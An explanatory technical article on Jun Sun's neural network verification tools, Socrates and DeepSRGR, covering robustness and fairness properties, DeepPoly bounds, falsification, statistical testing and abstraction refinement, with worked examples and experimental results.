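# Jun Sun's neural network verification tools: Socrates and abstraction refinement

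## From model checking to proofs about neural networks

Jun Sun is a professor of computer science at Singapore Management University (SMU). He works in formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a system does what its designers require, and he co-founded PAT, a tool that checks models of software for errors. Since about 2018 he has also worked on neural networks, and he co-wrote two tools that check whether a network has a stated property, such as giving a slightly altered photograph the same label as the original. Socrates (2020) is a platform that puts many kinds of network and property into one format. When a proof fails because its approximation is too loose, DeepSRGR (2021) tightens the approximation.

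Socrates comes from Sun's own group. Pham, Li and Sun (2020) introduced it in *SOCRATES* when all three worked at SMU, and Sun's System Analysis and Verification (SAV) Group lists Long H. Pham and Jiaying Li among its present and past research fellows. The Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work on DeepSRGR, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) presented in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*. Five of the paper's eight authors, including the first and the last, were at the Academy's Institute of Software in Beijing. Sun was the only author in Singapore, though his former doctoral student Jingyi Wang, of Zhejiang University, was also an author.

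### Model checking and where it stops

Sun received his doctorate from the National University of Singapore in 2006. He worked at the Singapore University of Technology and Design from 2010 to 2019 and then moved to SMU, according to the biography for his keynote *AI Safety through Programming?* (Sun, 2025). He became a full professor in January 2022, according to his curriculum vitae (Sun, 2024), which also shows that much of his earlier work was on model checking. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009) described the group's model checker in *PAT* and reported that it had found previously unknown bugs.

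A model checker works by exhaustive search. The user writes a model of the system and a specification, such as "two processes never hold the lock at the same time". A state records the value of each variable and the point each process has reached. The checker starts from the initial state and computes every state the system can reach in one step, then every state reachable from those, until it finds no new ones. If a state breaks the specification, the checker gives the user the path to that state as a counterexample. If none does, the specification holds for the whole model.

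The number of states a model checker may have to search doubles with each on/off variable, so ten variables give 1,024 states and forty give about a trillion. In *PAT 3*, Liu, Sun and Dong call this explosion the most serious disadvantage of model checking. They add that model checking generally works only on systems with finitely many states, so a real-time system, in which time is continuous, first needs an abstraction that groups states together. Their own contribution was to separate PAT 3's modelling languages from its search algorithms, so that eleven modules for different fields can share the same algorithms. Socrates later applied this idea to neural networks.

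This kind of search is poorly suited to neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. It runs for a fixed number of steps, so long executions are not a problem, but the inputs are. Between any two brightness values of a pixel lies a third, so no search can visit them all. The network is also hard to specify, because nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. As Albarghouthi points out, that is the reason for training a network in the first place. This leaves partial properties to check, of which robustness is the most studied. Finally, a trained network contains matrices of numbers rather than the conditions that an analysis tool can exploit in a programmer's code, such as "if the tank is full, close the valve".

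### Sun's reasons for the move

In a *Research Statement* of December 2023, Sun (2023) names AI safety as the newest of his three areas, after formal methods and software engineering. He finds it technically interesting and expects it to matter more as AI spreads. He also calls it "a fruitful and important application area" for his work on formal methods, because it supplies real systems whose robustness, fairness and privacy need checking. He admits that, after decades of research, formal methods are "still limited to small systems/programs", apart from a few large ones that took years of dedicated effort. Sun wrote this three years after Socrates, so he was explaining a move he had already made. A new *Research Statement* of December 2025 (Sun, 2025) puts AI safety and security first, and many of the publications it lists concern language models.

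Certification is also a goal in that later statement, and Sun was already working towards it in "The Science of Certified AI Systems", a project for which he won a large grant from Singapore's Ministry of Education. In February 2022 he explained the project to Alvin Lee of SMU's research office using the example of a photograph of Barack Obama. If one or two pixels are changed, a person sees no difference, but a face-recognition network may identify the face as Donald Trump's. A programmer can trace an error in an ordinary program to a line and fix it. In a network, Sun said, "every neuron participated in producing a result", so his group tries to measure which neurons contribute most to the wrong answers and to change those. The project is meant to produce tools for analysing and repairing networks, as well as certification standards. According to its proposal, which Lee quoted in August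 2025 while the work was still going on, abstraction, causality and interpretability "must be re-invented formally" before program analysis can work on networks.

An early step, from Sun's time at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, used statistics rather than proof. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) describes a way to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a network mislabels them, while the network is running. The group made small random changes to a trained network, kept the mutants that retained at least 90% of its accuracy, and counted how many gave an input a new label. With 5% of the neurons altered, ordinary pictures of handwritten digits changed label on 3.9% of the mutants on average, compared with 54.5% for pictures produced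 by the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack.

The detector therefore runs an input through one mutant after another until a statistical test can establish whether the label changes suspiciously often. This is a form of statistical model checking, which uses random samples to test whether a property holds with at least a stated probability. On the digits, the detector caught 96.4% of the adversarial inputs, using 74 mutants on average. Wang and colleagues explain that most attacks keep their changes small, so the altered input lands just across the boundary between two labels and a slight shift of the boundary puts it back on its original side. Attacks that go further past the boundary would presumably be harder to catch. The detector also checks only the inputs it is given. A guarantee about untested inputs requires verification, which Wang and colleagues describe in the same paper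 as computationally demanding and restricted to certain classes of network.

### What a verifier has to prove

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer takes the list of numbers x from the layer before it and computes Ax + b, where training has fixed the matrix A and the list b. An activation function is then applied to each entry of the result. The usual one in this research is ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a function, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula and verification would be easy. A classifier has one output for each label and chooses the label with the largest output. C(x) denotes the label chosen for a network input x.

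Local robustness at an input x, with radius r, is then the following condition:

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for all i

The radius r limits the largest change to any single input value, which is called the L-infinity distance. Every pixel may change at once, each by at most r. Sun's Obama example describes a different threat, in which only one or two pixels change. Local robustness also requires only that the network's answer stay the same, not that it be correct. A network that classifies a 7 as a 1 is locally robust at that image if it also classifies every nearby image as a 1. Robustness must be proved separately for each image.

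A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Testing can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, but no matter how many tests pass, the property may still fail on an untested input.

For ReLU networks a verifier can be both sound and complete. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input or blocks it. Once those choices are fixed for all neurons, the network is linear, and linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can check the property. But k neurons with an open choice produce up to 2ᵏ cases. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a solver, built by Katz and colleagues, that avoids many of these cases. According to *DeepSafe* (2017),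 which used the solver as its verification engine, Reluplex handles the linear constraints first and the ReLU constraints only when necessary, so it can often ignore many of the ReLU constraints.

Two sets of data and networks recur in such experiments. One is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so a network for it has 784 inputs, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and ten outputs. With a radius of 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, which makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images around a single digit. Enumeration is therefore infeasible here too, even though the number of images is finite.

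ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and *Reluplex* made a prototype of it a standard test. The prototype consists of 45 small networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs score the possible advice, which is to do nothing or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Because the inputs are few and each has a clear meaning, engineers can state properties beyond robustness. For example, Albarghouthi suggests that the network should advise a right turn when an intruder approaches from the left.

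### Over-approximation and refinement

Abstract interpretation avoids the 2ᵏ cases by giving up completeness. It computes an over-approximation, a set that is simpler than the exact set of a program's possible outputs and certain to contain it. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, pictures errors as a forbidden zone. If the over-approximation stays clear of the zone, the program is safe. If it touches the zone, the program may have a real error, or the overlap may come only from impossible behaviours that the approximation let in. Cousot calls the second case a false alarm.

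The simplest version keeps an interval for each quantity. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and consider x − x. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, and concludes that the result lies between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct, and they are tight enough to prove that the result stays below 2, but not that it stays below 0.5. They are loose because the intervals don't record that both terms are the same x. This happens constantly in neural networks, because one pixel feeds every neuron in the first layer, and later layers add and subtract those neurons' outputs.

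Cousot holds that automatic methods for checking programs can never eliminate all false alarms, because no algorithm can answer every question about what a program will do. That argument does not apply to a ReLU network of fixed size, since splitting it into its linear cases would eventually settle any robustness property. False alarms arise here from approximations made to save time. Yang and colleagues credit the AI² system with bringing abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018, and much of the work since then has gone into finding better shapes than intervals. DeepPoly, which DeepSRGR builds on, bounds each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons and would correctly compute x − x as 0.

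Better shapes still leave false alarms. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, published by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues in 2000, describes a way to deal with them in model checking. Its example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. To save states, green and yellow are merged into one state called "go". The checker then tries to prove that the light always turns red again. Because yellow can follow green, "go" can follow "go" in the merged model, and the checker reports a light that stays on "go" forever. The original light cannot do this, so the counterexample is spurious. The method replays the counterexample on the original system, finds the step where the replay fails, splits the merged state there, and runs the checker again. The loop ends when the checker proves the property or finds a counterexample that the original system can also produce.

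Two versions of an established model checker had failed to verify a Fujitsu circuit design with about 350 variables. A program using this method abstracted 144 of the variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error in the design.

Two parts of this recipe are hard to transfer to a network. Clarke and colleagues took their first grouping of states from the conditions in the program's text, and a trained network has no such text. The replay also needs a specific counterexample, which Yang and colleagues found challenging to construct in their setting. DeepSRGR therefore keeps the loop but guides refinement with the entire part of the over-approximation that violates the property.

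## Socrates: one format and several ways to check a network

By 2020 researchers had built many tools for checking neural networks, but few could read the same files. Reluplex took a text file of weights and handled only plain feed-forward networks with ReLU neurons. DeepPoly needed the type of every layer and concentrated on local robustness. ADF, a fairness tester, looked for one kind of discrimination. Pham and colleagues built Socrates because it was hard to compare such methods, or to apply one to a property its makers had not considered, even when the algorithm would have worked. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) describe the same problem in *DNNV*. Reluplex and another verifier, Neurify, had properties written into their code, so users had to program before they could check a new one.

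Socrates divides the work as PAT 3 does. A parser reads a task and passes it to the analysis engines, each of which supports certain kinds of network and property. The whole platform is about 2,400 lines of Python.

### A task in three parts

The user writes a task as a JSON file, a plain-text list of named values. Its three main parts are the model, the property and the engine. In Pham and colleagues' first example, the model is a classifier for MNIST digits with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The file gives the range of valid inputs, here 0 to 1, and the type, weights, biases and activation function of each layer. The weights can be in a separate file, and Socrates can also load a trained model from PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The format covers convolutional and residual networks as well as recurrent ones, which process a sequence such as a sentence one element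 at a time.

The example specifies the property with a template for local robustness, filled in with an image of a 7 and a radius of 0.1. The engine is a falsifier, and after about a second it finds an image within the radius that the network does not label as a 7.

The templates are shorthand for a more general assertion language, in which every property has the form "for all x, precondition implies postcondition". The language treats the network as a black box: M(x) is its list of outputs for the input x, and L(x) is the label it chooses. With d for the L-infinity distance and c for the radius, three common properties look like this:

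Local robustness: ∀x. d(x, x₀) ≤ c ⇒ L(x) = L(x₀)

Global robustness: ∀x, y. d(x, y) ≤ c ⇒ L(x) = L(y)

Individual fairness: ∀x, y. x[0] ≠ y[0] ∧ x[1] = y[1] ∧ … ∧ x[n] = y[n] ⇒ L(x) = L(y)

In local robustness, x₀ is one fixed input. In the fairness property, x[0] is a sensitive feature such as gender, and two people who differ only in that feature must get the same label. A network could satisfy this property and still discriminate through a feature correlated with gender, because the property covers only pairs of people who are identical in every other feature.

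Global robustness and individual fairness are harder to check because a counterexample is a pair of inputs. *CertiFair* (2022) describes the usual solution, which is to join two copies of the network into one larger "product" network and run an ordinary verifier on it. Reluplex had proved a form of global robustness this way, but only on small networks.

The definition of global robustness is also too strict, because every network that uses more than one label fails it. If you move in a straight line from an image the network labels 1 to one it labels 7, the label changes somewhere, and two points on either side of that change can be as close together as you like. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by requiring equal labels only where the network's confidence for one of the two inputs exceeds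 a threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adopts a similar condition for both robustness and fairness. The grammar of Socrates could express it too, since M(x) may appear in a precondition, but Pham and colleagues gave the version without a confidence condition and reported no experiments on it.

### Searching for a counterexample

Socrates has five engines. Three are verification algorithms: DeepPoly, a version of DeepPoly with abstraction refinement, and the algorithm that Yang and colleagues presented at TACAS 2021. Pham and colleagues developed the other two, a falsifier and a statistical engine, to work on every network and property the format supports.

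The falsifier looks for an input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition. It turns this condition into a number, the loss, which is zero when the condition holds and positive otherwise:

| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≥ b | max(0, b − a) |
| a > b | max(0, b − a + k), where k is tiny, such as 10⁻⁹ |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a ≠ b | 0 if they differ, k if they are equal |
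| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

Since no loss is negative, a sum is zero only when both parts are zero, and a product is zero when either part is. If the precondition is x[0] ≥ 0.5 and the current input has x[0] = 0.3, the loss is 0.2 and shrinks as x[0] rises. The optimisation algorithm L-BFGS-B then searches for the smallest loss, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature, while keeping every input value within its permitted range. An input with zero loss is a counterexample, but if the search stops before finding one, the property may still be false.

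Pham and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that predicts from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000. Three of its 13 input features are sensitive: age, race and gender. The task is to determine whether changing only these features can change the label for one given person. In less than a second, the falsifier finds that changing only the age value, from 4 to 2.8769, changes the label from 1 to 0.

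That counterexample is weak because the data set codes age in whole numbers, so nobody has the age 2.8769. The model part of the file gives each feature a range but cannot restrict it to whole numbers. The network may also treat ages 2 and 3 differently from 4, which would be real unfairness, but this result does not show that it does.

The rule for "not equal" has a more basic problem. To break robustness or fairness, the search must find an input whose label differs from the original. The loss stays at exactly k until the label changes, however close the input is to the boundary, so the slope is zero and gives L-BFGS-B no direction to search in. The rule for "equal" is also little help with labels, because it treats label 3 as further from label 0 than label 1 is, although the numbering is arbitrary. The falsifier still succeeds on hundreds of robustness tasks, so the program presumably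 compares the output scores behind the labels, which change gradually.

### Estimating a probability

Like Wang and colleagues' detector, the statistical engine uses statistical model checking. It assesses the probability p that a random input satisfying the precondition also satisfies the postcondition, rather than searching for the worst case. Pham and colleagues chose the sequential probability ratio test, a classic method, for this.

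The user chooses a target probability θ, a margin δ and two error rates, α and β. The test then decides whether the probability p that a sample passes is at least θ + δ or at most θ − δ. Either answer is acceptable if p lies in between. The test tracks the likelihood of the results so far if p is θ − δ, divided by their likelihood if p is θ + δ. This ratio starts at 1. Each sample that passes multiplies it by (θ − δ)/(θ + δ), which is slightly below 1, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − θ + δ)/(1 − θ − δ), which is above 1. The test accepts the property when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects it when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, so it needs few samples when p is far from θ.

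The example is an ACAS Xu property. If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network should never give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which marks the worst advice in this system. With θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005 and both error rates at 0.05, a pass multiplies the ratio by 0.945/0.955, or about 0.99, and a failure multiplies it by 0.055/0.045, or about 1.22. The test accepts the property once the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

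Pham and colleagues report that the engine accepted the property after 300 samples, but they leave out the calculation. Under the formulas, 280 passes in a row would have been enough, and a single failure raises the requirement to 299 passes, or 300 samples in all. If the figure is exact, this suggests that the engine had already drawn an input that breaks the property and simply counted it as a failure. The falsifier found a counterexample on the same network in less than a second.

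It is less clear how the engine draws its samples. In the published algorithm, it generates a random input and discards it if the precondition fails. That cannot work when the precondition contains an equality, as individual fairness does, because a random real number almost never equals a given value. It would not work for local robustness on images either, because the chance that a uniformly random MNIST image has every pixel within 0.1 of a given image is below 10⁻⁵⁴⁷. For the ACAS Xu example, Pham and colleagues explain that they draw each value directly from its permitted range. The engine finished the robustness and fairness tasks within minutes, so it must do something similar there, probably by holding the fixed features constant. The answer then depends on the sampling method, because p is a share of the inputs the engine draws, which may differ from the inputs the network will meet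 in use.

### What the experiments found

Pham and colleagues ran both new engines on 2,494 tasks: ACAS Xu properties, local robustness at a radius of 0.1, and fairness around given individuals. The falsifier found counterexamples for 1,002 tasks according to the results table, whose rows add up to that total, although the text gives 992. The falsifier took 1 hour 49 minutes in total, and the statistical engine took 41 to 44 minutes for each value of θ.

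| Network or property | Tasks | Falsified | Accepted at θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_ReLU_6_100 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| MNIST_Sigmoid_6_500 | 95 | 91 | 92 |
| MNIST_Sigmoid_6_500_PGD_0.1 | 100 | 10 | 98 |
| CIFAR_Conv_Small_ReLU | 59 | 59 | 45 |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 36 | 28 | 14 |
| Census, fairness | 86 | 24 | 45 |

On MNIST_ReLU_6_100, the falsifier found counterexamples to local robustness for 89 of 99 digits, while the statistical engine accepted all 99 at the strictest setting. The results are compatible because a single counterexample refutes local robustness, while the statistical engine tests only whether nearly all the images within the radius keep the label.

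This gap is very wide for images with so many pixels. Suppose all 784 pixels affect the difference between two labels' scores equally strongly. An attacker who moves every pixel by the full radius in the harmful direction produces 784 times the effect of one pixel. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their sum is typically about 16 times that effect, so the attack is about 48 standard deviations from the average random image. Real networks are not this simple, but a few hundred random samples are still unlikely to include such an attack, and at θ = 0.99 the engine accepts after 292 passes in a row.

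The statistical result is therefore a poor guide to safety against an attacker. For example, the benchmark includes both MNIST_Sigmoid_6_500 and a version of it trained to withstand attacks, with "PGD" in its name. That training cut the falsified tasks from 91 of 95 to 10 of 100, but the statistical engine accepted nearly all the tasks for both versions.

On the fairness tasks, by contrast, the statistical engine did better than the falsifier. For the Census network it rejected 41 tasks at θ = 0.99, a threshold at which each rejection requires at least three sampled counterexamples. The falsifier found counterexamples for 24 tasks, so random sampling must have succeeded on at least 17 where the guided search failed. With only three sensitive features to vary, random samples cover the possibilities quite well, and a flat loss may have hindered the guided search.

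ACAS Xu allows a more exact check of Socrates's falsifier, because Reluplex had already settled most of its ten properties. Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 35 of 36 networks and of property 8 in the one network concerned. It proved the rest except for property 7 and four cases of property 1, where it ran out of time. Socrates's falsifier found 28 of these 36 known violations, missing seven of property 2 and the one of property 8. But it took only 23 seconds on property 2, while Reluplex had taken almost 23 hours, on a different machine, to find its 35 counterexamples. The team behind Reluplex later judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

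Socrates comes with a benchmark of 12,347 tasks, but it is less varied than one might expect from its size. The 2,494 tasks used in the experiments cover 73 networks. Nearly all the others, about 10,000, check the local robustness of a single convolutional network at different MNIST images. Pham and colleagues left a comparison of their engines with existing ones for later, although making such comparisons possible was a main purpose of the platform.

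### The formats that others adopted

Pham and colleagues thought ONNX, an open file format for trained networks, lacked features that analysis requires. Shriver and colleagues chose it for their framework, DNNV, and put the property in a separate file written in a language based on Python. They object that Socrates's JSON needs new conversion programs, whereas most machine-learning frameworks already support ONNX. They also prefer to keep networks and properties apart, so that users can store a network once and check many properties on it. This second objection is weaker, since a Socrates file can point to weights stored elsewhere.

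Each engine in Socrates is a Python class inside the platform, while DNNV translates a task for one of 13 existing verifiers and runs that verifier. If the verifier can check only robustness, DNNV adds layers to the network that turn the original property into a robustness property. Shriver and colleagues report that these steps raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. Development has since slowed, and Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* page dates the latest release to August 2022 and lists no code contributions in the last year it covers.

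The common standard today is ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property. The first version of VNN-LIB was in one respect narrower than Socrates's language, because a query could refer to only one network with one input and one output. To state global robustness, users first had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. Their new version allows a query to refer to several networks, or to the same network twice, and a verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. It also gives numbers a type, which Socrates's language does not. Many verifiers calculate as if networks used exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Under the new standard, the user must explicitly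 permit a verifier to treat the numbers as exact.

Socrates's ACAS Xu example has a related problem with units. The precondition requires the distance to the other aircraft to be at least 55,947.691 feet, but the counterexample gives it as 0.6 because the network works on a rescaled input. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, addresses this with a language in which the user writes the conversion into the specification. Its compiler turns the same specification into both queries for a verifier and a loss function for training the network, using rules similar to those in Socrates's falsifier.

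In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that all 24 main-track benchmarks were available in VNN-LIB 2.0, and that the organisers want to use only that format from next year. Thirteen tools took part, including SobolBox and Agate. Agate, a new tool entered by Shriver, reads ONNX and VNN-LIB 2.0. SobolBox uses L-BFGS-B, as Socrates does, but it first spreads samples across the input range and starts its search from the most promising ones.

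Socrates was not among the entrants, and there is no clear public sign that anyone still maintains it. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) is the latest known work to build on it. The paper adds an engine for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a network so that a small pattern on any image makes the network give the label the attacker wants. The engine tries to prove that no pattern of a given size can do this for a chosen set of images, and it succeeded on 455 of 510 tasks.

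## How DeepSRGR tightens a proof that failed

One of the verification engines in Socrates is the DeepSRGR algorithm. When a DeepPoly proof fails, the algorithm computes tighter bounds for the inputs and neurons involved, then runs DeepPoly again.

### DeepPoly's two lines for every neuron

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as still one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation. DeepPoly treats each neuron as two steps, a weighted sum and a ReLU. For the result of each step, it stores a lower and an upper bound as numbers, and another pair as linear expressions in earlier neurons. For a weighted sum, both expressions are the sum itself, so this step loses no precision.

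DeepPoly computes numeric bounds by back-substitution. It replaces each neuron in an expression with its linear bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain, and then inserts the limits of the inputs. To compute an upper bound, it replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their upper linear bounds and neurons that have negative coefficients with their lower ones.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, two inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and a neuron adds ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). Each ReLU can reach 2, so interval arithmetic allows the sum to reach 4. DeepPoly bounds the two ReLUs from above by 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. The sum of these bounds is x1 + 2, which is at most 3. No single input brings both ReLUs to 2, and the true maximum of their sum is 2.

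The remaining error comes from the way DeepPoly handles an uncertain neuron. Suppose the input x of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU bends at zero, so no straight line can follow it, and DeepPoly encloses it between two:

Upper line: u(x − l)/(u − l)

Lower line: either 0 or x

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph and is furthest off at the bend, where it is −lu/(u − l) too high. With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is 0.5x + 1 and the gap at the bend is 1. Both lower lines are valid, and DeepPoly uses the line 0 if u ≤ −l and the line x otherwise, because that choice encloses the smaller area. It keeps only one because back-substitution would otherwise have to follow every combination. A sum of 20 such neurons with positive coefficients would have 2²⁰ lower bounds, about a million.

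If the range of x lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and DeepPoly represents it exactly. In a ReLU network, all loss of precision therefore comes from uncertain neurons, whose ranges cross zero. Narrowing such a range reduces the error, and narrowing it until it no longer crosses zero removes the error.

To prove local robustness, DeepPoly computes a lower bound on y_c − y_t, the score of the original label c minus the score of a rival label t. It subtracts before it substitutes so that shared terms can cancel. In Singh and colleagues' example network, the two outputs have overlapping ranges, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, but their difference is never below 1. The proof is complete if the lower bound is positive for every rival. Otherwise, DeepPoly has no verdict and, as Yang and colleagues complain, offers very little insight into why.

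### The region where a rival would win

A counterexample would have to satisfy all of DeepPoly's linear bounds, because those hold for every input within the radius. It would also have to satisfy y_c ≤ y_t, because the rival wins or ties. Yang and colleagues call the set of points that meet all these conditions the spurious region, although at this stage it may still contain a real counterexample.

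Back-substitution has no place for the extra condition. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes it as a greedy method for a linear program, which DeepPoly uses for speed. A general linear programming solver is slower but accepts any linear constraint, including one on the outputs. DeepSRGR combines the two:

1. Run DeepPoly and list the rivals it could not exclude.
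2. Take one rival and form its spurious region. If the solver finds that no point satisfies all the constraints, exclude this rival and go on to the next.
3. Otherwise, use linear programming to find the lowest and highest value of each input and each uncertain neuron within the region. Any neuron whose new range no longer crosses zero stops being uncertain.
4. Run DeepPoly again with the smaller input ranges and the new neuron ranges. If the lower bound on y_c − y_t is now positive, exclude the rival.
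5. If not, return to step 2 with the new bounds, for at most N rounds per rival. Yang and colleagues normally set N to 5.

The network is locally robust at the given input if the algorithm excludes every rival. If any rival remains, it returns "unknown". The algorithm never reports a property as false because it does not look for a real counterexample. If one exists, the algorithm just uses up its rounds.

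In step 4, DeepPoly must use the solver's ranges for the hidden neurons. Otherwise it would recompute them from the inputs alone, without the condition that the rival wins, and might get wider ranges. Step 3 takes the most computation because each lower or upper bound needs its own linear program. An MNIST network with 784 inputs requires 1,568 linear programs for each rival in each round, not counting those for the hidden neurons.

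### An example small enough to check by hand

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

x3 = x1 − x2

y1 = ReLU(x3)

y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5)

The property to prove is y2 > y1. Since x1 + x2 + 2.5 is never below 0.5, the second ReLU always passes its input, and y2 equals that sum exactly. The only uncertain neuron is the first one. Its input x3 ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper line is 0.5·x3 + 1. DeepPoly uses this line in place of y1:

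y2 − y1 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (0.5(x1 − x2) + 1) = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are −1, where it equals −0.5, so the proof fails.

DeepSRGR then adds the condition y2 ≤ y1. The difference y2 − y1 is now at most zero, so the expression that bounds it from below must be too, which simplifies to x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3. Only a small triangle in one corner of the input square satisfies this. Because x2 is at least −1, x1 can be at most 0, and because x1 is at least −1, x2 can be at most −2/3. Within the triangle, x3 ranges from −1/3 at (−1, −2/3) to 1 at (0, −1).

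| | First DeepPoly run | After linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| x2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to −2/3 |
| x3 | −2 to 2 | −1/3 to 1 |
| Upper line for y1 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25 |
| Lower line for y1 | 0 | x3 |
| Lower bound on y2 − y1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

With the new upper line, the second DeepPoly run computes:

y2 − y1 ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.25) = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25

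This is again smallest when both inputs are −1, where it now equals 0.25. A positive difference contradicts y2 ≤ y1, so the region is empty and one round has proved the property.

The neuron is still uncertain at the end, so the gain comes entirely from its narrower range. When both inputs are −1, x3 is 0, which is the bend of the ReLU. The first upper line is 1 too high there, and the second is 0.25 too high. Subtracting these errors from the true minimum of y2 − y1, which is 0.5, gives the two bounds in the table, −0.5 and 0.25.

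### Why an empty region is a proof

The 0.25 bound holds only for the small box in the corner that the second run covers, not for the whole input square. Most permitted inputs, such as (1, 1), lie outside that box. The argument is a proof by contradiction, and the new ranges describe a supposed counterexample.

Suppose some input within the radius lets the rival win. The neuron values the network computes on that input satisfy DeepPoly's bounds, so they form a point in the first spurious region. The solver's ranges cover the whole region, including this point. The second DeepPoly run is sound for all inputs and neurons within those ranges, so its bounds also contain the point, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. If any round's region is empty, no such input exists. Inputs outside the ranges need no further proof, because the solver has already shown that the rival cannot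 win there.

The same argument lets the algorithm reuse its results. Excluding a rival s proves that y_c is greater than y_s for every permitted input, so the algorithm can add y_c ≥ y_s as a constraint when it checks the next rival.

DeepSRGR assumes exact arithmetic. The original DeepPoly allows for rounding errors, but Yang and colleagues wrote their own version that ignores them, because linear programming that accounts for rounding was too slow for their experiments.

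### Rounds that need not settle

Each round need not give a smaller region than the last, and the process need not close in on a single answer. This is because DeepPoly may choose a different lower line when a range changes, so a narrower range can make the approximation worse at some points. For a ReLU with an input between −2 and 3, u is larger than −l, so DeepPoly uses the lower line x, and an input of 1 gives an output of at least 1. If the range shrinks to −2 to 1, the area rule switches to the lower line 0. DeepPoly then allows an input of 1 to give an output of 0, which is impossible and which the wider range had ruled out.

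The choice of lower lines could keep switching from round to round, but Yang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that even in an endless run the regions approach only finitely many limits. There are finitely many combinations of lower lines, so at least one must recur infinitely often. The rounds that use it give regions that shrink towards a limit, each inside the one before. If only one combination keeps recurring, there is exactly one limit. The theorem does not guarantee that a limit is empty when the property is true, nor does it establish how many rounds are enough. In practice, the process stops after at most N rounds.

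Two optimisations in the published paper make the rounds more effective. The first gives the solver both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, along with the upper line. Together they enclose the ReLU in a triangle, the tightest shape that linear constraints can give for a single neuron. Yang and colleagues took the triangle from Planet, an earlier verifier. DeepPoly has to avoid it because of the combinations it would create in back-substitution, but for a linear programming solver the second lower line is only one more constraint. The triangle should also reduce the switching problem, since the triangle for a smaller range always lies inside the triangle for a larger one. The DeepPoly runs between the linear programs still have to choose one lower line.

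The second optimisation is to start with the smallest spurious region, because small regions are easier to empty and each excluded rival adds a constraint that helps empty the larger regions. The regions are hard to measure, so the algorithm starts with the rival whose lower bound on y_c − y_t is closest to being positive.

Yang and colleagues listed a third optimisation in their preprint but left it out of the published version. Because a network's scores change continuously with its input, the original label must tie with a rival somewhere on the way from the original input to a counterexample. It is therefore enough to search for exact ties, which form a smaller region. This would not help in the worked example, because y2 = y1 leads to the same inequality for x1 and x2.

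### Merging neurons, splitting neurons and doing without a solver

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply abstraction to the network itself. They merge neurons to get a smaller network whose single output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output always stays under a limit, so does the original's. To make merging safe, they first copy neurons until each one has outgoing weights of one sign and pushes the output in only one direction. This can make the network four times as large, but merging can then reduce every hidden layer to four neurons. If the verifier finds an input that is not a counterexample for the original network, they split some merged neurons again and rerun the verifier.

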